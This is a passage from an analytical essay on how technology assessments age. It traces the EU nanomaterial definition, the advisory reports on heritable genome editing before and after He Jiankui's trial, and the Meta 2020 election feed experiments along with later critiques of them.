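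Neither of the definition's main numbers was based on evidence of harm. The Commission's scientific advisers said that 100 nanometres was a common convention with no scientific evidence to support it as the limit. They suggested that only 0.15% of a material's particles need fall within that limit. The Commission thought this would cover far too many ordinary materials and chose 50%, though it let lawmakers go as low as 1% where health, safety, the environment or competitiveness required it. It expected the definition to become outdated and, citing the speed of technical progress, promised a review by December 2014, mainly to decide whether 50% was the right threshold.

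The review began on time and ended seven and a half years late. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, consulted users and published three reports in 2014 and 2015. The last set out the options that became the basis for the revision. According to the European Commission's *Review of the Commission Recommendation 2011/696/EU on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022), the Commission then published a roadmap in 2017, included the review in its chemicals strategy in 2020, and held a consultation in May and June 2021 that received 137 responses. It adopted the new definition on 10 June 2022. Most of the scientific work was ready within a year of the deadline, and the other seven years were spent mostly on administration.

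The threshold stayed at 50%. Despite strong objections from non-governmental organisations, the Commission removed the option of a lower threshold, which no EU law had used. Its staff replied that a fixed definition does not stop regulators from acting on materials with a smaller share of nanoparticles. The other changes were mostly clarifications.

One of the 2022 changes to the Commission's definition closed a gap exposed by graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Physicists in Manchester described how they had isolated it in October 2004, three months after the British academies reported. Graphene is thinner than one nanometre, so in 2011 the Commission had to add graphene flakes by name, along with two other forms of carbon. The 2022 text covers any sufficiently thin plate, rod, fibre or tube, whatever its chemical element. This part of the definition is now much less likely to go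 out of date, because new sheet materials will be covered without another amendment.

While the review dragged on, regulators in different fields went their own ways:

| Area of EU law | What regulators did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Biocides (such as disinfectants) | Copied the core of the 2011 definition | 2012 |
| Medical devices | Copied the core of the 2011 definition | Proposed 2012, adopted 2017, applied from May 2021 |
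| Chemicals (REACH, the main EU law) | Added duties for substances in "nanoform", using the 2011 definition | Adopted 2018, applied from January 2020 |
| Food and cosmetics | Kept their own older definitions and waited for the review | No change by 2022 |

The last row shows a drawback of promising a review and then missing the date. Officials in the food and cosmetics sectors had begun considering how to align their definitions with the 2011 text, but they stopped when the review started. The European Commission acknowledges that the prospect of a revision slowed the definition's adoption in other laws. Its staff now recommend leaving the new text unchanged for at least five years, so that lawmakers have time to adopt it.

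The changes to REACH come closest to meeting the British academies' request that regulators treat nanoparticles as new substances, and they took effect fifteen and a half years after it. Since January 2020 companies have had to describe the nanoforms of their substances separately and supply safety information on them. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *Nanomaterials*, these duties begin at one tonne a year. The academies had wanted regulators to reconsider such thresholds as evidence came in, and the British advisers warned in 2007 that one tonne might be too high. At the time Thomas Swan, a chemicals company in County Durham, was making kilograms of carbon nanotubes a year.

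The Joint Research Centre (2025) reported that REACH and several other laws were still using the 2011 definition three years after it was replaced. This probably does little practical harm, because the old and new definitions are so similar and the science of particle size changes slowly. For most of the eleven years before its replacement, the 2011 definition was out of date mainly in a formal sense, and the wait for a decision was the larger problem.

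### Assessors in the laboratory

Guston and Sarewitz had proposed in 2002 to avoid such delays by making assessment part of the research. In their real-time technology assessment, researchers would simultaneously study how society had responded to comparable technologies, map who was working on what, track public opinion and media coverage, and bring scientists and lay people together to discuss possible consequences.

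Guston and Sarewitz described how the last strand would work. Social scientists visit a laboratory, learn where its work is heading and write a scenario, S, of the likely effects. The laboratory's researchers then discuss S with members of the public, and together they develop alternative scenarios. Afterwards, the researchers may ask different questions or pick different applications. Both groups keep diaries or answer surveys, and the method has worked if one of the alternatives comes about instead of S.

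One example was an idea for tiny porous crystals that would float in the air and soak up pollution. People would surely worry about breathing them in, and the chemists could hear this before committing to a design. The proposal's weakness is that nobody can observe what the same laboratory would have done without the visitors, so it is hard to tell whether a change in direction came from the discussions or would have happened anyway.

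Guston later directed the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University, which the National Science Foundation funded from 2005. The centre mapped research and surveyed opinion, and in 2008 it helped convene panels of lay people at six US sites to discuss using new technologies to enhance human abilities. The centre's closest project to the laboratory part of the 2002 design was led by Erik Fisher and placed social scientists and humanities scholars in about twenty laboratories. Each visitor met the researchers regularly to discuss whatever decision they faced that week, including the opportunity, the relevant considerations, the alternatives and the possible consequences of each alternative.

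Fisher and other participants reported that these conversations sometimes led researchers to change an experiment, a choice of material or the way they handled safety and waste. There was almost no publication lag, because the assessor was present when decisions came up. But the changes were small, and most of the evidence comes from people who took part in the project.

Critics complain that work of this kind influenced researchers more than rules. The 2002 design made that likely. Guston and Sarewitz wanted to test whether deliberation would change laboratory researchers' decisions, and they treated policy options as a possible by-product. They also wanted assessment to spread beyond parliamentary advisory offices, which they thought too isolated from research, but assessors outside those offices work further from legislators.

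Guston has described the goal of anticipatory governance as building society's general capacity to manage new technologies, so the lack of a resulting statute does not show that the approach failed. But capacity is difficult to measure, and a government that wants to know whether the money was well spent would need a more specific result.

Scale was another limit, as Guston and Sarewitz had expected. In 2002 nanotechnology was already too large and varied for any single assessment, so they proposed pilot projects and hoped that success would spread the method, perhaps over several decades. Twenty laboratories are a reasonable number for pilot projects, but they are a tiny share of the field.

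### Were the vaccine particles foreseen?

In December 2020 regulators in Britain, the United States and the EU authorised the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. These vaccines carry genetic instructions for making a viral protein. The instructions are fragile and do not enter cells easily, so manufacturers enclose them in lipid nanoparticles, balls of fatty molecules roughly 100 nanometres across. People have since received billions of doses, which makes lipid nanoparticles one of the most widely used nanotechnologies in medicine.

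Early forecasters expected nanotechnology to have medical uses. *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers*, an early review of the US programme, included drug delivery in its timeline of expected advances, and Guston and Sarewitz listed targeted drug delivery and gene therapy among the possible uses of nanotechnology. Lux forecast in 2004, according to Pharmaceutical Processing World, that nano-enabled medicines would become significant only after 2010, once they had completed lengthy human trials. The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering thought that many medical applications might be ten years or more away, partly because of testing. This caution was justified, as the first medicine to use lipid nanoparticles, a treatment for a rare nerve disease, won US approval in 2018, and the Covid-19 vaccines followed two years later.

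A reader in 2004 could have learned from these forecasts that particles would one day carry drugs, but not that health services would be injecting them into much of the world's population within 17 years. The academies' summary does not mention vaccines, and the early discussion of nanomedicine was mostly about diagnosis and steering drugs to particular sites in the body.

Some of the academies' safety advice proved more useful than a prediction would have been. They advised anyone testing particles for drug delivery to look for effects on cells and organs far from the intended target. Vaccine developers ran animal studies of where the lipid particles travelled, and regulators examined the results. The Council for Science and Technology also agreed in 2007 that nanomedicines needed no new legislation for the time being, because the existing trials were extensive. The vaccines went through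 the ordinary system for approving medicines.

In 2011 the European Commission set pharmaceuticals apart from its definition of nanomaterial, leaving the sector free to use the term "nano" in its own way. The *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) then limited the definition to solid particles, excluding micelles (clusters of soap-like molecules) and the droplets in emulsions. Lipid nanoparticles are soft and made of fatty molecules, and it is not obvious whether the definition covers them. The Commission adopted this wording 18 months after the first Covid-19 vaccinations that used them.

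## Heritable human genome editing, 2015 to 2026

Assessors' advice on human genome editing was tested sooner than advice on nanotechnology, where years could pass without any event that tested it. The US National Academies published a report on human genome editing in February 2017, and 21 months later He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twins whose DNA he had altered when they were embryos. The academies' committee had wanted much more research before anyone tried this.

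### How an edit becomes heritable

The most common editing method, CRISPR-Cas9, adapts a defence that bacteria use against viruses. A researcher pairs Cas9, a protein that cuts DNA, with a short strand of RNA that matches about 20 letters of the target DNA. The RNA guides Cas9 to the matching stretch, Cas9 cuts both strands, and the cell repairs the break. The repair often adds or removes a few letters, which can disable a gene. If the researcher also supplies a DNA template, the cell may copy it and correct a fault.

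According to the National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017), a change to a patient's blood or liver cells affects only that patient. But a fertilised egg gives rise to every cell in the body, including those that later make eggs or sperm, so a child born from an edited embryo can pass the edit on. Editing embryos also often causes mosaicism, in which some cells carry the edit and others do not, so a clinic that removes one cell for testing cannot be certain about the rest.

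### The reports and the births

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 April 2015 | A team in Guangzhou publishes the first attempt to edit human embryos |
| 1–3 December 2015 | The American, British and Chinese academies hold an international summit in Washington |
| 14 February 2017 | The US academies publish *Human Genome Editing* |
| 25–28 November 2018 | News of the twins breaks, and He defends the work at a second summit, in Hong Kong |
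| 30 December 2019 | A court in Shenzhen sentences He to three years in prison |
| 3 September 2020 | The US academies and Britain's Royal Society publish a second report |
| 12 July 2021 | The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes its recommendations and a governance framework |

The Guangzhou team used embryos that could not lead to a live birth because two sperm had fertilised the egg. They injected 86 embryos and tested 54 of the survivors. Cas9 had cut the target gene in 28 of them, and only four carried the intended repair.

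The organisers of the Washington summit concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. They also called for regular review of the question as knowledge advanced.

### What the 2017 committee would have allowed

The academies gave the follow-up study to a committee of 22 people. One was Gary Marchant, the legal scholar who had written about the widening gap between technology and law. The committee concluded that clinical trials of heritable editing might be permissible one day, under ten conditions. Four of them limited which cases could qualify:

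- there is no reasonable alternative
- the aim is to prevent a serious disease or condition
- there is convincing evidence that the gene causes the disease or strongly predisposes people to it
- the edit converts the gene to a version that is already common and associated with ordinary health

The other six covered how a trial should run. Researchers would need credible data on risks and benefits, rigorous oversight, plans to follow the children and their descendants, and as much transparency as privacy allowed. Society would have to keep reassessing the benefits and risks with public input, and there would have to be reliable mechanisms to stop the technique from spreading to other uses. The committee thought nobody should go ahead if these conditions could not be met.

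This was a noticeable change from 2015, when the summit's organisers had made broad consensus a precondition. The committee asked instead for continuing public participation. *Reproductive genome editing and the U.S. National Academies Report*, a critique from the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group opposed to heritable editing, called the conclusion a striking departure from legal bans in dozens of countries. The critique quotes the committee as writing that trials "should be permitted", but the next word in the committee's recommendation is "only". The National Academies' press release also emphasised permission, with the title *With Stringent Oversight, Heritable Human Genome Editing Could Be Allowed* (2017).

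The committee acknowledged that terms such as "reasonable alternatives" and "serious disease" were "necessarily vague", and expected societies to interpret them differently. It thought opponents might find the conditions so strict that they would prevent every trial. In the United States, Congress had barred the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since December 2015 from considering any application to start such a trial. The committee noted that this would drive development to other countries, "some regulated and others not".

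### How He Jiankui's trial measured up

The trial's application to a hospital ethics committee was dated 7 March 2017, three weeks after the academies' report came out, and cited the report as the first approval of heritable editing for serious disease. The trial recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. It targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Some people of European descent inherit a version missing 32 DNA letters, and those with two copies resist most HIV infection.

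He presented the work as ethical and medically necessary. Set against the committee's conditions, the case looked like this:

| Condition | What He offered | The critics' answer |
|---|---|---|
| No reasonable alternative | Couples affected by HIV faced stigma and had trouble getting fertility treatment | The trial washed the fathers' sperm, which by itself makes infection of the child very unlikely |
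| Serious disease | HIV infection | The embryos had no disease, and people can avoid HIV in other ways |
| A gene that causes the disease | CCR5 | The working version of CCR5 is the normal one |
| Change only to a common, healthy version | An imitation of the 32-letter deletion | The twins received different changes, whose effects nobody had studied in people |
| Rigorous oversight | A hospital's ethical approval | Provincial investigators concluded that He had forged the ethics papers |
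| Transparency | An entry in China's register of clinical trials | He registered the trial on 8 November 2018, 17 days before the news broke |

The fourth row is probably the most damaging scientifically. One twin had lost 15 letters from one copy of the gene and kept the other copy intact, so she may have gained no protection from HIV. The trial therefore exposed her to the risks of editing even though its own data gave little reason to expect a benefit.

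The court also fined He three million yuan, about $430,000 at the time, and revealed that a third edited baby had been born, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology’s future uses*.

### Did events overtake the report?

The argument that the 2017 report was out of date within 21 months depends on the report's forecast. The committee wrote that heritable editing "may not go forward for some time" and called mosaicism a serious impediment to clinical use in embryos. A reader could reasonably have inferred there was plenty of time to build safeguards.

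The National Academies committee was right about the technology. The data that He Jiankui presented in Hong Kong included signs of mosaicism, and the edits were not the intended ones. The committee's evidence was also recent, with citations to web pages that staff had consulted as late as 30 January 2017, 15 days before publication. Even if the committee had updated the report every month, the trial would have failed the same conditions.

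According to the provincial investigators, He began assembling a team in June 2016, while the committee was still at work. The ethics application was ready 21 days after the report was published. The trial then ran in secret for more than a year and a half, so for most of the 21 months people only appeared to be following the report.

The second explanation, that the report was current but unenforceable, therefore fits much better. The National Academies committee had itself described this weakness in its survey of national rules. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention bans changes to the genome that descendants would inherit, but by 2017 only 29 countries had ratified it, and even they had to pass their own laws to put it into effect. The committee thought identical rules for every country were impossible to achieve, and it worried about "regulatory havens", countries whose lax rules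 would attract clinics and patients. China already had guidelines against using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, but no specific criminal penalty for doing so, and the court convicted He of practising medicine illegally.

Although the report was stale, it was not ignored, since the trial's paperwork cited it. Its vague wording let a committee of 22 agree, but also helped an applicant who wanted to sound compliant. A blunter report might have given He Jiankui less cover, but it probably would not have stopped his project, which was under way before anyone had read the report.

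Some people who could have raised the alarm knew of the plan. Matthew Porteus, a Stanford paediatrician who had served on the 2017 committee, later said that He Jiankui told him about it in February 2018. Porteus objected strongly and urged He to consult senior colleagues in China, but he had no international body to report the matter to.

### What the later committees changed

The births led to two further assessments. Research Money's *Human genome editing is not safe for clinical use* describes the first, a 224-page report by a commission of 18 experts from ten nations convened by the US academies and the Royal Society. The academies announced the commission in May 2019, and it reported about 15 months later.

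The commission concluded, according to the Royal Society's *Heritable genome editing not yet ready to be tried safely and effectively* (2020), that nobody should start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones. No technology had met that standard. The commission also made some of the vague 2017 wording more specific. It said first uses should be limited to serious diseases caused by a single gene, and to couples who had no other way to have a healthy, genetically related child or had very poor odds of doing so. It defined very poor odds as a case where a quarter or fewer of the couple's embryos would be unaffected and an attempt at embryo screening had already failed.

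*Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020), from the National Academies and the Royal Society, also proposed a standing international panel to review the science regularly and a body to which people could report suspected misconduct. The panel would have turned a one-off assessment into a continuing one, but six years later it does not appear to exist.

The Center for Genetics and Society's *Setting Aside Social Concerns and Public Participation, Scientific Committee Maps a Pathway* objected that the academies had asked for a pathway to clinical use before society had decided whether it wanted one. This fairly describes the commission's task, which was conditional on society finding heritable editing acceptable.

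The WHO had appointed its own committee in December 2018. The committee's reports of July 2021 dealt mostly with who should act, and recommended a global register of trials and a confidential way to report illegal, unregistered or unsafe work. The committee tested its framework on scenarios, including one about unscrupulous clinics. Such advice goes out of date slowly because little of it depends on the editing method, but the WHO cannot compel a government to follow it.

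### What changed in the laboratory

The editing methods changed during both academies' studies. In April 2016, a team at Harvard that included Alexis Komor introduced base editing. It uses a modified Cas9, which nicks only one DNA strand, attached to an enzyme that converts one DNA letter into another. The 2017 committee covered this line of work only briefly, in a passage on CRISPR variants that make single-letter changes without cutting both strands.

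The committee did not foresee how badly ordinary CRISPR could damage its target site. It worried mainly about cuts elsewhere in the genome, which it thought were becoming very rare. In July 2018 researchers in Britain reported large deletions at the target site in mouse and human cells. The usual test had missed them because it copies only a short stretch of DNA around the target. If a deletion removes one end of that stretch, the test copies only the cell's other, intact version of the gene, and the cell looks normal.

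Prime editing, which nicks one strand and writes in new DNA letters from a template carried on the guide RNA, appeared in October 2019, five months after the academies announced the second commission. In June 2020, three teams posted evidence of serious damage in human embryos. A group led by Dieter Egli at Columbia University found that about half the breaks it made went unrepaired, and that embryos could then lose part or all of a chromosome. The commission published its report less than three months later. The chapter on the science covered both newer methods, and the difficulty of controlling how embryos respond to a double-strand break was one of the commission's main reasons for caution.

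The 2020 report is more than six years old, and Egli's group has produced some of the evidence that made it out of date. In June 2026 the group posted a preprint on base editing in human embryos, and Nature published the study in September. *A study in Nature sheds new light on DNA repair* (2026), from IOCB Prague, which took part in the study, reports that early embryos repair single-strand damage well and double-strand breaks much less reliably. The collaboration began in 2021, so a committee relying on published results would have waited five years for this one.

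Scientific American reported that the edited embryos had no large deletions or chromosomal abnormalities, but most were mosaic. The researchers estimated that editing would have to happen between 5 and 12 hours after fertilisation to prevent mosaicism. Embryos survived only when the team delivered the editor as a protein, and those given it as RNA stopped developing. The commission's conclusion therefore still holds, although mosaicism and toxicity are now more prominent reasons for it than chromosomal damage.

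Chinese researchers have used base editing on human embryos since 2017. In June 2026, the University of Cambridge's *First use of precision editing to study human embryo development* announced that scientists had used the technique to study what a gene does in early development.

### The stem-cell society's partial update

The International Society for Stem Cell Research has kept its advice more current than the academies have. In its 2016 guidelines, the society called heritable editing premature and said it should be prohibited for the time being. It revised the whole document in May 2021, eight months after the second academies report, and kept heritable editing among the activities it does not currently permit. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist who had sat on the 2017 committee, chaired the revision.

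In 2025 the society updated only the part on embryo models, which are structures grown from stem cells that resemble early embryos. The 2021 text had sorted these into "integrated" models, which include the tissues that support an embryo, and simpler "non-integrated" ones, and had set lighter review for the second group. In 2023 several laboratories reported integrated human models resembling embryos about two weeks after fertilisation, and the two groups became hard to tell apart. The 2025 update dropped the distinction and required review of all three-dimensional models. It kept the ban on placing one in a womb and added a ban on growing one to the point of viability.

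A partial update was quicker because a smaller group had to agree on a few recommendations, whereas the 2021 revision had needed dozens of experts to agree on everything from laboratory cell lines to unproven stem-cell treatments. The rest of the text stayed in force, so nobody had to reopen the argument about heritable editing. The society also owns its guidelines and can change them without a vote of governments, unlike the European Commission with its nanomaterial definition, which other laws had copied.

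The gain in speed was modest, though. The update came four years after the 2021 revision, compared with five years between the two full editions, and the new rules came about two years after the new models. Like the academies' reports, the guidelines bind only scientists whose universities, funders or journals require them, and private companies may not need any of the three.

### Companies and laws in 2026

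Several companies now want to do openly what He Jiankui did in secret. Undark (2026) names three American start-ups that want to edit embryos for pregnancies: Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics began in 2025 as Manhattan Project. Its co-founder Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) that the company wanted to work "in the light, with transparency". It closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders, and Tie started Origin Genomics the same month. Origin Genomics says that it will work only in the United States, under an independent ethics board, on severe inherited diseases. Stein (2026) reported in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* that the company was testing its technology on cells in New York by late September.

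Company money is also reaching academic research. Zimmer (2026) reported in The New York Times that Nucleus Genomics, whose chief clinical officer is a co-author of the Columbia study, will support the next stage of Egli's work. Federal money cannot pay for research that creates or destroys embryos, so any future committee will probably have to rely partly on evidence from firms with a commercial interest in its conclusions. Federal law does not require ethical review of privately funded embryo studies, though universities generally conduct it. Komor told Scientific American that a "gentleman's agreement" had limited embryo editing in American academic laboratories, and that the Columbia team may have broken it. Egli disagrees that the work opens the way to enhancement, citing the toxicity it found.

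The law on using edited embryos to start a pregnancy is stricter. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited heritable editing, a few with exceptions, and none that expressly permitted it. China made implanting an edited embryo a crime from March 2021, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. British law also forbids it. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium.

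The American barrier is a clause in an annual spending law, so it lapses unless Congress renews it. NPR reported that some observers expected the Trump administration's support for deregulation and fertility treatment to weaken it. According to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*, Tie cites "Right to Try" laws in several states as another way around it. These laws give patients access to treatments that the FDA has not approved. Legislators wrote them for existing patients, and it is doubtful that the laws could override a federal ban on trials involving embryos.

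## Social media and its effects, 2018 to 2026

Social media companies redesign their products continually, sometimes in the middle of a study. Gene-editing methods also improved while the genome committees were at work, but human embryos stayed the same. The companies most often change the feed, the stream of posts a user scrolls through. Software ranks the posts by predicting which will hold that user's attention, so a small adjustment can change what millions of people read.

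By 2018 politicians in the United States and Europe were asking whether social media feeds spread falsehoods, set voters against each other and harmed teenagers. The best way to find out is to change the feeds of randomly chosen users and compare those users with the rest, but the companies control the feeds.

### The 2020 election study

In 2020 Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) agreed to run such experiments with outside academics during the US presidential election. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics and chose 15 others. Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds and could not censor the findings, according to *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023). The academics took no payment from Meta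 and registered their analysis plans before they had the data.

Meta put invitations at the top of users' feeds in August and September 2020. About 14.6 million people saw one and 193,880 of them, or 1.3%, agreed to take part, according to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. In the main experiments, Meta altered some participants' feeds from 24 September to 23 December and left the others' alone. Participants received five surveys, two of them before the changes began. The team used the same approach to test several changes:

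| What changed for the treated group | People in the study | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of ranked posts | About 23,400 on Facebook, 21,400 on Instagram | July 2023 |
| No reshared posts | About 23,400 on Facebook | July 2023 |
| About a third less content from politically like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | July 2023 |
| Account switched off for six weeks, for payment | 19,857 on Facebook, 15,585 on Instagram | May 2024 |
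| No political adverts for six weeks | 36,906 on Facebook, 25,925 on Instagram | 2025, as a working paper |
| Posts from untrustworthy sources removed | Nearly 16,000 | July 2026 |

The changes had large effects on what people saw. Facebook participants with a chronological feed saw 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources and 43% less uncivil content. They also spent about a fifth less time on the site than the control group (37% more than the average monthly user, compared with 73% more). Yet Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, detected no change in political polarisation or knowledge.

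Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, cut the share of posts from like-minded sources from 53.7% to 36.2%. They found no measurable effect on eight attitudes and could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, roughly enough to move a person in the middle of the population past another 5% of it. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* also detected no change in voters' knowledge, views or turnout. The deactivation experiment came closest to finding an effect on the vote. It measured a small fall in reported support for Donald Trump that just missed the team's threshold for statistical significance.

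Stroud and Tucker said they did not know why attitudes had stayed the same. Three months might have been too short, people have other sources of information, and the platforms had already had years to influence them. Small changes in everyone's behaviour might also add up to an effect that comparing individuals cannot detect. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) that feedback between people makes society-wide effects hard to infer from such trials.

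The first four papers appeared on 27 July 2023, 31 months after the feeds returned to normal. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* noted that the team had promised 16 papers and that only one more came out in the following year. Researchers were still publishing new papers from the 2020 data in 2026. In April, *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Appel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimated that deceptive networks had reached at least 37 million Facebook users. In July, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reported the last experiment in the table, five years and seven months after it ended.

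### What had changed by publication

When the first results came out, American users were no longer looking at the feeds that the researchers had tested:

- In 2021 Facebook began reducing the amount of political content in its feed.
- Instagram made its feed much more algorithmic in the summer of 2021, under pressure from TikTok, whose app shows an endless series of short videos chosen by software.
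- In March 2022 Instagram gave users the option of a chronological feed.
- In July 2022 Facebook filled its main feed with more posts from accounts that users did not follow and moved friends' posts to a separate chronological tab. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that month that recommendations of this kind made up about 15% of the feed and would more than double by the end of 2023.
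- Elon Musk had bought Twitter in October 2022 and was rebuilding it, and renamed it X in the same week as the papers came out.

The Instagram results were the most out of date. The American political scientist Kevin Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, said the chronological-feed study was "already historical" when it appeared, because concern about Instagram's algorithm had mostly arisen after 2020. The Facebook results remained somewhat more relevant, since the site still ranked posts from friends, groups and pages.

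By the time the 2026 paper came out, its intervention could no longer be carried out in the United States. The researchers had counted a source as untrustworthy if Meta's outside fact-checkers had caught it posting falsehoods at least twice, and Meta ended its US fact-checking programme in April 2025. By this definition, the median Facebook user got 1.1% of posts from untrustworthy sources. In UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu pointed out that the definition also treated anything the fact-checkers missed as trustworthy. For content about Covid vaccines, misleading posts that nobody had flagged had an estimated 46 times the total impact of those the fact-checkers caught.

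### The emergency measures

Meta also changed the feed during the experiment. Around the November 2020 election, it introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a September 2024 letter on the website of the journal *Science*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues argued that these measures had affected the chronological-feed experiment. The control group was supposed to show the effects of Facebook's ordinary ranking, but for part of the experiment its feed contained unusually little misinformation.

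In a separate Meta dataset on links to news, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than usual during the emergency period, from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. The emergency period covered 51 of their experiment's 91 days. If the 24% cut applied on each of those days, the ordinary ranked feed would have contained about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. This correction is rough, because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and the rise in election falsehoods could have hidden part of the drop.

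According to Tech Policy Press' *We Know a Little About Meta's Break Glass Measures* (2024), the study's researchers stood by their results and replied that they had always presented them as more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had also warned that the results might differ with another ranking system. However, readers could not have learned from this warning that the ranking had changed halfway through. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* says that the original papers did not mention the emergency measures.

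The criticism most weakens the claim that the ranked feed protects users from falsehoods. The finding that attitudes did not change still stands as a result about that autumn, though the surveys that measured it took place after the election, when the measures were in force. Thorp and Vinson (2024) discussed the dispute in the same month in a Science editorial, *Context matters in social media*.

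Bagchi and colleagues also pointed out that the academics had registered their plans in advance, whereas platforms do not register changes to their algorithms. The public still does not know when most of the 63 measures began or what they did. A company could therefore improve its feed during a study and change it back later. Nobody has shown that Meta did this to influence the study, and the measures had another obvious purpose, but only a record of the changes could rule it out.

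### Temporal validity

Munger (2019) had described the underlying problem in *Knowledge Decays* a year before the election. Researchers have long asked whether a result from one place holds in another. Munger uses "temporal validity" to mean whether a result holds at a later time.

The argument starts with a condition that economists use when they apply a result from one place to another. Let $X$ be the relevant characteristics of a person and their surroundings, and let $D$ be 0 in the place studied and 1 in the place where somebody wants to use the result. For every set of characteristics $x$, and some small positive number $\delta$, the condition is

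$$\delta < \Pr(D = 1 \mid X = x) < 1 - \delta$$

Every sort of person and setting in the new place must also exist in the old one, so that the two can be compared. If $D$ = 1 means "later" instead of "elsewhere", this condition fails whenever something new appears. Munger's example is censorship. Before smartphones spread, researchers could study how censorship affected the news that people received, but they could not have learned from that period's data what would happen once crowds carried cameras. Similarly, a Facebook user in 2023 who watched strangers' videos chosen by software had no counterpart in the 2020 experiment.

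Taken strictly, Munger's argument would make all knowledge useless as soon as anything new reached everybody. Munger calls that claim extreme and accepts that people have to judge whether the new situation is similar enough to the old one for the knowledge to apply. *Gnostic notes on temporal validity* (Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues, 2024) argues that Munger is still too pessimistic, because theory and background knowledge can connect old findings to new settings.

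Evidence from fields that change more slowly supports them. Munger cites a study of how the sexes of a family's first two children affect whether the parents have more. It used 166 sets of national census data, and with more than 50 of them the researchers could usually predict the effect in another country or year without bias. Social media research has no comparable collection of data. The 2020 study covers one country in one election, and Munger doubts that Meta would agree to repeat it.

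A later experiment on X had a different result. X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) could assign people to one or the other for seven weeks in 2023 without the company's help. According to Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism*, turning the ranking on moved users towards more conservative opinions, and the effect persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. The researchers think that the ranking led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following. That could explain why turning the ranking off did so little in the Meta study. But X under Musk and Facebook in 2020 were very different, so the results may also differ because of the platform or the year. The paper appeared in April 2026, nearly three years after the experiment.

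### Two official reports on adolescents

Two American reports assessed social media's effects on teenagers' health in 2023. On 23 May the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, wrote in an advisory, *Social Media and Youth Mental Health*, that there was not enough evidence to call social media sufficiently safe for children and adolescents, and ample sign that it could seriously harm them. On 13 December a National Academies committee concluded in *Social Media and Adolescent Health* that the research did not support the claim that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the population.

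These conclusions differ mostly over the burden of proof, though the press often treated them as opposites. Murthy found that no one had shown the platforms were safe, and the committee found that no one had shown they were harming young people in general. The committee accepted that social media could hurt some adolescents and help others. It asked for common standards on platform design and transparency, and for better access to data.

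The advisory combined recent figures on use with much older evidence on health. Its statement that up to 95% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used a social media platform came from a 2022 Pew Research Center survey. Its most widely repeated health claim, that adolescents who spend more than three hours a day on social media face twice the risk of poor mental health, came from a study by Kira Riehm and colleagues, who followed 6,595 adolescents between 2013 and 2016. The newest of those data were more than six years old when the advisory was published. The advisory also cited a rise in depression among students after Facebook reached their colleges between 2004 and 2006, when the site was mainly a directory of profiles.

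Teenagers had changed platforms in the intervening years. TikTok launched in the United States in August 2018, after Riehm's data ended. By 2022, according to Pew, 67% of American teenagers used it, while the share using Facebook had fallen from 71% in 2014–15 to 32%. Most of the long-term studies that the National Academies committee could review had also begun before short video became dominant, so although the committee could discuss how such feeds work, it had little evidence on how years of watching them affect children.

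Neither body assessed AI chatbots as a risk to adolescents, although ChatGPT had come out in November 2022. In 2025 the advocacy group Common Sense Media reported that 72% of American teenagers had used an AI companion, a chatbot designed for personal conversation, at least once. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) urged researchers not to repeat the weaknesses of social media research when studying AI.

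### Losing access to the data, and a right to it

While officials were asking for better data, companies were withdrawing data they had offered. In 2023, Twitter ended free access for researchers and Reddit restricted access. Meta has not updated the dataset that Bagchi and colleagues used since 2022, so nobody could use it to repeat their check for the 2024 election. In August 2024, Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to see which public posts were spreading. Meta offered a replacement, the Meta Content Library, but only to researchers whose applications it accepted through a partner institution.

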